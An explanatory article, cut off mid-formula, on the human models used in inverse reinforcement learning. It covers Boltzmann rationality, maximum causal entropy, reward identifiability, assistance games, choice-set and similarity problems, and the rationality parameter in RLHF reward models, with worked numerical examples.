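# Boltzmann-rational and stationary models of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, and the case for relaxing them

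## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what is assumed about the person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or step, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward function from it.

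Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, which is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million recorded trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A more ambitious use is to find out what people care about, so that a machine can help them get it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two uses. A false reward function is good enough for imitating a driver if it reproduces the driving, but not for learning the driver's real preferences.

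Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a rule that turns wants into actions, called a human model. The usual model describes a person who is exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward, has one fixed reward function, understands the environment and does not change in response to the machine. Researchers do not believe this is literally true of people, and they have proposed many replacements. The concern with all of them is that a more flexible model fits more behaviour, so the behaviour may narrow down the reward less.

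### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. A driver crossing a city is one example. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is mostly the junction the car has reached. The *actions* are the turns available there. The *transition function* gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. A turn onto the ring road always leads to the next junction, while a turn towards a drawbridge leads to the far bank nine times in ten and into a queue otherwise. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s, by action a, to state s′.

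A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of reward one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step from now and as 8.1 when it comes two steps from now. The discounted sum over the whole journey is the *return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities stay the same over time. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the driver can expect from there onwards. IRL relies most on a related quantity, the value of taking one particular action now and choosing perfectly ever after:

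Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

Here E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. Q* appears on both sides, so a computer solves the equation by starting from a guess for Q* and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values converge.

### Three models of the person

Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads. The driver may like the view or may have made a mistake, and recording more of the driver's behaviour won't settle which. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that unlimited data can reveal how an environment works, but can reveal a person's goal only if the observer assumes how goals and behaviour connect. That assumption is the human model, and three versions of it are standard.

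The simplest is *optimality*: the person only ever takes actions with the highest Q*.

A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes every action sometimes, and better ones exponentially more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choice favours better options. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person approaches perfect choice. (Some papers call β the temperature, which is loose: in the physics behind the formula, temperature is 1/β.)

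The third model is *maximum causal entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a choice is. It is zero when the person is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In this model the person maximises reward plus a bonus for spread, where H is the entropy of the choice in each state and α sets the size of the bonus:

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

The policy π that maximises this sum is also exponential, with P(a | s) proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α). Q_soft satisfies the equation for Q*, except that a softened maximum, α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α), replaces the maximum.

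For a single decision the two exponential models are the same, with β equal to 1/α, but over several steps they differ. Q* is the value of an action assuming the person chooses perfectly afterwards, which is a strange thing to assume about someone who makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational driver can take a wrong turn at any junction, yet values each turn as if no mistakes will follow it. Q_soft accounts for the randomness of later choices, and is also higher for actions that leave more good options open.

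*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference between the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models with three equally good paths from A to B. One path branches off alone at the first fork, and the other two share a stretch before they split. A Boltzmann-rational traveller finds two equally good turns at the first fork, so the lone path gets half the trips and the others get a quarter each. The same model gives different proportions for the return trip from B, though the paths are the same. Under maximum entropy, each path gets a third. The choice of model therefore changes what an observer infers from the same trips. If a third of the trips follow each path, an observer using maximum entropy will conclude that the traveller has no preference, while one using the Boltzmann model with β at 1 will conclude that the traveller values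 the shared stretch more highly, by about 0.69.

### Working backwards from a choice

Let a driver have two routes, worth 10 and 8, and let β be 1. The probability of the better route is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

With β at 3 it would be 99.8 per cent.

An observer who does not know what the driver wants can work backwards from the driver's choices. If the driver takes the first route on 88 of 100 trips, the ratio of 88 to 12 is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2. In the Boltzmann model, that logarithm equals β times the difference in value between the routes. The observer learns only this product, so the difference could be 2 with β at 1, 20 with β at 0.1, or 0.2 with β at 10. A driver with a weak preference who chooses carefully can therefore produce the same counts as one with a strong preference who chooses carelessly, and the observer cannot separate β from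 the scale of the reward. The observer also cannot recover the routes' absolute values, since with β at 1, any two routes whose values differ by 2, such as 110 and 108, would produce the same 88 trips.

The driver's dozen mistaken trips on the second route let the observer estimate how much better the first route is, up to the factor of β. If the driver chose perfectly and always took the first route, the observer would learn that it is at least as good as the second, but not how much better. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to conclude from the dozen trips on the second route that the driver values the two routes equally.

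When the observer has seen only a few trips, it needs to assign probabilities to the possible reward functions. Suppose there are only two, both equally likely initially, and β is 1. One assigns 10 to the first route and 8 to the second, and the other swaps these values. A single trip on the first route moves the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favour of the first reward function, a probability of 88 per cent. A second such trip multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1. A trip on the other route divides the odds by 7.4, so the final odds depend only on the number of trips on each route, not on their order.

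### From one reward function to a distribution over behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the field's starting point, assumed perfect choice and characterised the whole set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is very large and always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. To pick one reward function, Ng and Russell added heuristics. They preferred one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one that is non-zero in only a few states. Linear programming then finds the answer efficiently. But these heuristics reflect the researchers' preferences about reward functions and add no evidence about the person.

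Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on a single answer. They start from a prior probability for each reward function and update it on the record of states and actions:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor comes from the Boltzmann formula. Their brief justification is that a higher Q* ought to make an action more likely, and that the exponential form does this and is "easy to reason with". A computer then takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step requires only the ratio of two probabilities, so the computer doesn't have to calculate the intractable constant that would make all the probabilities sum to one. In the special case where the policy is optimal and fully known, the most probable reward function under a prior that favours values near zero is the one Ng and Russell's older method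 chooses.

In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than the earlier one. Both demonstrators were programs. One had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates some imperfect choices, but it did not test the method on human ones. The method is also limited by the computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments.

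Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole paths rather than single actions. They describe each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the recorded trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no assumptions beyond those averages. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Fitting the weights is simple in principle, because each is adjusted according to the gap between the feature's average in the recorded trips and its average under the model, until the gaps close.

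One test of the path model used data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely path shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a Boltzmann-rational model fitted to the same data and 72.4 per cent for a rule that predicted the fastest route. The path model also gave the real trips higher probability. Its advantage over the Boltzmann model was statistically significant but small for route prediction, and we can't tell from a prediction score whether the fitted weights are what the drivers cared about.

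The path model works poorly where outcomes are random, though roads are nearly deterministic. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of whole paths is the sum of the randomness in the person's choices and the randomness in the environment. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, so the model would send drivers towards a drawbridge just because nobody knows whether it will be up. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) maximise only the randomness in the person's choices. Each choice in their model can depend on what the person has seen so far, but not on whether the bridge later turns out to be up. They also prove that, among all predictors that use the same information, theirs has the smallest loss in the worst case consistent with the observed features. This guarantee concerns prediction and does not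 show that the inferred reward is correct.

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL. Versions with neural networks run in environments far too large for the random walk used in Bayesian IRL.

### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Suppose the human model is exactly correct, β is known and the record is endless. The reward function still isn't unique. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a second reward function:

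R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, and it doesn't change behaviour. If Φ is 5 at one square and zero everywhere else, and γ is 0.9, then driving into the square adds 4.5 to the reward. Driving out subtracts 5 one step later, which discounts to 4.5, so the two cancel. Over a long journey, every such term cancels against its neighbour except −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can alter. A driver who likes reaching the square and equally dislikes leaving it therefore behaves just like a driver who doesn't care about it.

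Random outcomes are a second reason that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The turn towards the drawbridge leads to the far bank with probability 0.9 and to the queue with probability 0.1. Only the average reward affects choice, so a reward of +1 for the bank and −9 for the queue, which averages to zero, leads to the same choices as a reward of zero for both. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, this kind of redistribution across outcomes, and multiplication by a positive constant.

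In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to differences that do not matter. Which differences matter depends on how the reward function will be used. A machine that acts in the same environment, with the same discounting, can ignore the differences that remain. But if the bridge starts sticking half the time, the first of the two reward functions averages −4 for that turn while the second still averages zero. They can then recommend different routes, and the old record cannot be used to tell which is right. A similar problem arises in parts of the city the driver never visited. Gleave and Toyer point out that reward functions can agree on everything in the demonstrations and disagree about the best action somewhere else.

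*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for a person who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, resolves the ambiguity in the reward. A shaping term that cancels at one discount factor doesn't cancel at another. An experimenter can't easily change a person's discount factor, so varying the environment looks more practical, but the reward function must then stay the same across environments.

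### Where the human model enters an assistance game

A person's reward function doesn't by itself determine what a machine should do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Their remedy is the *assistance game*, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these ingredients:

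- a set of states, and a separate set of actions for each player;
- a transition function that depends on both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ.

The initial state and the reward parameter θ are drawn at random once, and only the human is told θ. At each step, the human and the robot both observe the state, act, and receive the same reward. That reward depends on θ, so the robot has a reason to find out what θ is.

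It finds out by watching. If the robot currently gives probability b(θ) to each possible reward parameter and then sees the human take action a_H in state s, its new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The second factor, the probability that a person with wants θ would act this way, is a human model. If that model is the Boltzmann formula, the update is the Bayesian step of Ramachandran and Amir. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise describe classical IRL as the robot's best response to a human whose policy is fixed in advance.

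One could instead solve the game for both players together. The solution then includes the human's policy, which may involve teaching as well as acting well. This is also a demanding model of the human, because it assumes that real people play their half of the solution. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) kept the human's policy fixed while training an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In the experiments on the training algorithm, a model that imitates human play made the human's moves. For simplicity, these moves depended only on the current state and the goal, not on the assistant's earlier actions.

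### The assumptions, one by one

The standard model makes six assumptions about the person, and every one of them saves computation.

The model assumes that the noise in a person's choices is exponential in form and independent from one choice to the next. Under this assumption, misjudging a junction on Monday makes a driver no more likely to misjudge it on Tuesday. The probability of a whole record is then a product with one factor per choice, and its logarithm is a sum, which standard optimisers handle well. The exponential form can be derived from axioms, but the Bayesian paper shows that convenience was reason enough to adopt it.

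The reward function is assumed to stay fixed, so every observation is evidence about the same unknown, and more data improves the estimate. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to pooled data from 25 drivers, recorded at all hours of the day over 12 weeks. If the drivers' wants could change freely from trip to trip, the number of unknowns would grow as fast as the data. The assistance game makes the same assumption, since θ is drawn at random at the start and never redrawn.

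The standard model assumes that the driver has correct beliefs about the environment. Q* depends on the transition function, and the observer uses the true one, as if the driver knew it too. This leaves one decision process to solve, in which only the rewards are unknown. Without this assumption, the observer would have to infer what each driver believes about the city as well as what the driver wants. If a driver took a detour because they wrongly believed a bridge was closed, an observer using the standard model would take the detour as a sign that the driver dislikes bridges.

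The person is also assumed to plan consistently. They discount by the same factor at every step, care about average return and not about risk, and expect to carry out tomorrow the plan they made today. These assumptions allow the equation for Q* to work backwards from later values to earlier ones, and Rawat and Rust give the standard proof that repeating such a calculation converges to a single answer. Speed matters because fitting a reward function typically means solving the decision problem again for each candidate, and one pass over a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions takes on the order of ten million operations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a long line of psychological work showing that people often respond to risk, and that hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is steepest for short delays,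 describes them better than a constant factor.

*No learning.* Ramachandran and Amir state this one outright. The person's policy is stationary and does not depend on earlier actions or observations. The person may have learned beforehand, but not while the observer is recording. This is what made the order of trips irrelevant in the two-route example, and it lets the observer treat the hundredth trip as the same kind of evidence as the first. (Models with a deadline relax it slightly, since the best turn may depend on the time left even for a driver who learns nothing new.)

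One assumption is that the person doesn't respond to the machine. They act as though nobody were watching, or at least follow a rule that the machine's behaviour can't change. Data collection and inference can then happen separately. In an assistance game with a fixed human rule, the human becomes part of the environment, and the robot faces a single-agent planning problem with one hidden quantity, θ. That problem is already hard. If the person also adjusts to the robot, the human model changes whenever the designer changes the robot's policy, and data gathered under the old policy may no longer describe how the person will behave.

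## Why choice is given exponential noise, and where the options come from

Bayesian IRL adopted the exponential formula because it was easy to work with. Psychologists and economists had derived the same formula decades earlier, some from assumptions about how a person's choices from different menus should relate to each other, others from assumptions about where the noise comes from. Their derivations show which behaviour the formula excludes, including some that people do show.

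### Four derivations of the exponential form

The psychologist Duncan Luce published his choice axiom in 1959. Take a menu A and a smaller menu B made up of some of its options. For any option a in B, Luce required that

P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(B from A)

Choosing a road from the whole map is then like choosing a group of roads first and a road within that group second. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg et al., 2021) shows that this is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a driver makes three trips on the motorway for each one on the coast road, a new tunnel may draw trips from both, but the remaining trips must still split three to one. IIA therefore rules out a driver whose tunnel trips all replace motorway trips.

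If every option has some chance of being chosen, Luce's axiom holds exactly when each option a has a number α(a) such that its probability is proportional to exp(α(a)). Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so the theorem shows only that each option has a fixed weight, which need not be related to reward.

The link to reward needs a stronger condition, that the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) sets out the argument, which goes back to Luce. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option that is better by d, and suppose three roads are worth 10, 8 and 6. The odds of the first over the third must equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third, so ψ(4) = ψ(2) × ψ(2). The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d)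 = exp(βd). With β = 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 for a difference of 2 and 55 to 1 for a difference of 4. With only two options, this constraint doesn't apply, and many other increasing functions of the difference would work.

A second derivation, random utility, starts from noise. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a true value plus a random disturbance, and that the person picks whichever total is highest at the moment. The economist Daniel McFadden later built statistical models of choice on the same idea. Suppose the disturbances are independent and each follows a *Gumbel* or double exponential distribution, in which the probability of a disturbance below x is

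exp(−exp(−βx))

Suppose a person chooses the option with the highest sum of value and noise, and the noise is drawn independently for each option from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The choice probabilities are then exactly Boltzmann, with a larger β for narrower noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that when every option has independent noise of the same shape and the menus include three options, only the Gumbel shape satisfies Luce's axiom. When all menus are pairs, other shapes satisfy it too. The normal distribution does not, but Luce found its predictions for pairs virtually identical to those of the Gumbel.

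Random utility can break the axiom in ordinary situations. Suppose a diner thinks restaurant a is worth 2 or 5 and restaurant b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Each evening the diner picks whichever seems best that day, so a beats b in three cases out of four. Now add a third restaurant that is always worth 3. It wins when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, which leaves a with two cases and b with one. The odds of choosing a over b have fallen from 3:1 to 2:1. Pitis uses these numbers for Thompson sampling, a standard machine learning method that draws a random estimate from its own uncertainty and acts on it.

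Maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to whole paths, is a third route. For a single choice, the observer knows only the average value that the person achieves, and looks for the most spread-out probabilities p that match it, which means maximising

−Σ p(a) log p(a) + β Σ p(a) Q(a)

where the probabilities must sum to one and β is set so that the average comes out right. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(a) proportional to exp(βQ(a)). This argument constrains the observer and not the person. It rules out reading any pattern into the choices beyond their average quality, but if the person does have a pattern, such as always erring to the left, the derivation gives no reason to expect otherwise. Economists have a version that is about the person, in which people pay for information about their options. Pitis cites work by Matějka and McKay, who derived the same exponential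 form from a particular measure of that cost.

None of this settles how a person should value a choice that comes later. Standard expected-utility theory values a random choice at the average of its outcomes, whereas maximum causal entropy adds a bonus for spread. Pitis's axioms, published in July 2026, reconcile the two by separating chance, where the environment picks the outcome, from choice, where the agent does:

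- *Expected utility under chance.* The value of a lottery over fixed plans is the average value of the plans. This rules out an agent whose ranking of two plans flips when both are mixed with the same third plan.
- *Consistency over time.* The agent ranks two plans for tomorrow the same way today as it expects to rank them when tomorrow comes. This rules out planning to leave a party at ten and, at ten, preferring to stay.
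- *IIA for choices.* The odds between two actions depend only on their difference in value. This rules out taking the best action 90 per cent of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Between roads worth 10 and 8, such a rule gives odds of 19 to 1, but once a road worth 11 opens, the two old roads are equally likely.
- *IIA for values.* An action's probability depends only on how much the agent would lose if the action disappeared. This rules out valuing a choice at its plain average. Losing one of several equally good actions would then cost nothing, whether its probability was a half or a tenth.
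- *Monotonicity.* Better actions are more likely, and improving an option never makes the menu worse. This rules out perfect choice, which gives the second-best and third-best actions the same probability, zero.

With at least three actions, an agent satisfies all of these exactly when its choices are exponential in Q and the value of each state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))

That is the softened maximum from the maximum causal entropy model, so the axioms support that model and not the older one, in which a fallible person assumes they will choose perfectly later. With β at 1, a menu of two roads worth 10 each is worth 10.69. Removing either road lowers the menu's value by 0.69, and 1 − exp(−0.69) is one half, the probability of choosing that road.

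This proof is limited evidence about people. Pitis offers the axioms as guidance for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe human choice. The condition on values is new and strong, and much of the proof depends on it. Experiments are needed to establish whether people's choices satisfy IIA, and critics had a counterexample within a year of Luce's book.

### Two buses and a car

Suppose a commuter likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the car should keep its half of the trips. But the Boltzmann formula treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three equally good options, so the car's share falls to a third. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to a tenth.

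The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of similar options in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and the buses became the standard illustration. An observer who uses the formula to infer preferences from choices will also draw a false conclusion. If the commuter still takes the car for half the trips and each colour of bus for a quarter, the observer will infer that the commuter prefers the car to either bus by 0.69, when the commuter has no preference.

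The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options, not from the shape of the noise. If three equally good options each get an independent draw from the same distribution, each is highest a third of the time, whatever the distribution. A commuter who feels like taking the bus this morning feels like taking either bus, but the model makes a separate draw for each colour of bus.

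Duplicating options does no harm if each is copied the same number of times. Yellott imagined offering someone a coffee, a tea and a milk, and then offering the same number of identical cups of each. The total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under the exponential formula it does. Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The probabilities are distorted when one kind of option is split into more entries than another.

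Econometricians have a partial remedy called *nested logit*. It sorts the options into groups, chooses a group and then chooses within it. The value of a group is the softened maximum of its members' values, with its own parameter β_k, while a second parameter μ controls the choice between groups. For the car and two buses, the probability of the car works out as

1 / (1 + 2^(μ/β_k))

If μ equals β_k, this probability is one third, as in the Boltzmann model. If μ is half of β_k, it is 0.41, and as μ becomes small relative to β_k, it approaches one half. But someone has to decide in advance which options belong together, which is easy with buses and much harder with, for example, a language model's possible answers. In an example from Pitis, a model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Together the paraphrases get 91 per cent of the probability,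 and the distinct answer gets 9 per cent.

The problem is extreme in robotics. A *trajectory* is a complete motion from start to finish, and shifting an elbow by a millimetre produces another trajectory that is almost as good. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that some trajectories have many such neighbours, while others, such as those that squeeze between two obstacles or run close to a joint's limit, have few. The many good alternatives in a crowded region make a demonstration there look improbable, so the robot learns too little from it, while it learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region.

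Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is its list of features, such as length or distance from a table, and R is its reward. The function s measures how similar ξ is to another trajectory ξ′, and it falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. In the commuter example, no other option is similar to the car, so it keeps a weight of 1. Each bus has one exact copy, so it gets a weight of a half, and the car again gets half the trips.

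LESS adds nothing that has to be estimated from a person's choices. The width of the bell curve determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar, and Bobu and colleagues fit it to the set of possible trajectories. But LESS also assumes that the robot's features capture similarity as people see it. A person who only wants a short path may still think of all the paths to the right of an obstacle as one kind of path, so the features may have to include things the person has no preference about.

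To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with two equally short paths, one on each side of a central obstacle, and a worse path through the obstacle that served as the check. In this group, 47.5 per cent chose the left path. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more short paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent did.

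The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people, the plausible range is about 26 to 57 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence against Boltzmann than for LESS in particular. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

The evidence that LESS improves what a robot learns is less clear. In simulations, inference worked better when the robot used the same model, LESS or Boltzmann, that had generated the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. A good method should reach similar conclusions from different samples. In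 the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the two did not differ with 300 or 1,000. LESS was less consistent than Boltzmann when the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions then dominate the Boltzmann inference, which makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate. The arm experiment could not measure accuracy because there was no true reward to compare against.

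### Options the person never considered

LESS still assumes that the robot knows which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper and larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

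Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the shopper values the cheap packet more by 2, or values the flashy one more by 2. A shopper who saw only the flashy packet would have bought it under either hypothesis, so the odds should stay even. The robot instead moves them to 7.4 to 1 in favour of the shopper preferring flashy packaging.

When a person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, the robot can tell that it made an error and fall back on a cautious default. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the robot has no such sign of its error. They simulated people demonstrating paths through four grids containing lava, and gave the robot a mistaken list of the paths the person could have shown. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the mistaken list instead of what it would have inferred from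 the correct one. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. "Best option" in the table means the best on either list.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options, and more | No | 0.228 |
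| Some of the person's options, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, since most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. The average regret was also close to zero when the person had the best option. Freedman and colleagues prove a general version of this result for averages. The expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and any pair of lists is as likely to occur with the robot's and the person's swapped. This is because swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain. A particular robot with a wrong list may still do badly.

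The severe failures are in the last row, where the maximum regret is 24.7. In one example, the person can show only two poor paths and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that path and several better ones, but not the path the person rejected. The chosen path is the longest on the robot's list and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants long paths through lava.

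Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. That is sensible for the lava, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. The shopper had only one option, and if the robot's list adds only better ones, the robot will treat the purchase as evidence for the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that most of the lists in their experiment were random, so we can't tell from the averages how often such cases occur with real people. They did test one realistic bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal because the word "goal" suggests an ending. This small error produced a regret of 0.67.

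### How noisy to assume people are

The most widespread use of the Boltzmann formula today is probably in training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual rule for the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

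P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(βr_A) gives exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)), which is Boltzmann choice between two options. If β is 1 and the scores differ by 2, people should pick the better answer 88 per cent of the time, as with two routes worth 10 and 8.

When there are only two options, the axioms no longer single out the exponential, as both Yellott and Pitis note. Copies can still cause errors, because the reward model later scores many answers. Pitis cites Wanqiao Xu and colleagues, who found that reward models trained on this rule misrank answers when the candidates include many near-duplicates of one kind of answer.

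Developers commonly set β to 1 or leave it out. With one kind of feedback and a constant β, this is often harmless, because rescaling the reward can compensate for the error. In that setting, a theorem discussed later shows that a wrong constant β does no harm if data are unlimited. But β matters when data are scarce and something else fixes the scale of the reward. It also matters when some choices are noisier than others, because a single rescaling cannot correct the ratio between two values of β.

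Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They modelled three kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices from different sets of options. In a *demonstration* the person chooses one of the available actions at each step, in a *comparison* one of two trajectories, and in an *emergency stop* when to halt the robot. They tested these in a grid of coloured squares with a reward for each colour. All the candidate reward functions had the same overall size, so a change in reward scale could not offset a change in β.

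They first estimated β by giving a simulated person known rewards to pursue, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was noisier than the default β of 1 implied, using the estimate gave much lower regret than using the default. Overestimating the noise did little harm.

The driver with routes worth 10 and 8 shows why the two errors are so different. Suppose the driver takes the worse route once, and the observer must decide whether the routes are worth 10 and 8 or the reverse. If the observer assumes a β of 0.1, the trip favours the wrong hypothesis by only 1.2 to 1. The ratio rises to 7.4 to 1 at a β of 1 and to about 400 to 1 at a β of 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general result that the likelihood of the true reward after a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

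They also offer a proof that if a person never errs, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With it included, a reward function that separated the options more widely than the true one would make the same perfect choices more probable, and so would fit better. Their own results are consistent with this. Underestimating β barely changed how well the robot acted, but it made the inferred reward values less accurate, which matters if the aim is to find out how much people care about something.

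Real people's errors are not Boltzmann noise, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated biased people. Some were short-sighted, some gave too much weight to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic about outcomes. They scored regret so that 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random. For a simulated person with the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β made no difference for optimism, because an optimist plans around the wrong probabilities and adding noise to the model can't reproduce that error.

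Whether it is better to ask a person for a demonstration or a comparison also depends on β. A demonstration is a choice from a very large set of options, so it reveals a lot if the person chooses well. A noisy person (low β) will often choose one of the many options that reveal little, and a comparison can leave those options out. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β, even when β was the same for both.

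Seven people then tried the task, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, and the method requires people to be able to pursue a reward that an experimenter assigns. That is practical in a grid of coloured squares but much less so for someone's considered preferences.

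Noise may also vary within one kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. Their example is the Linda problem, a classic in psychology. After reading about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

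β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

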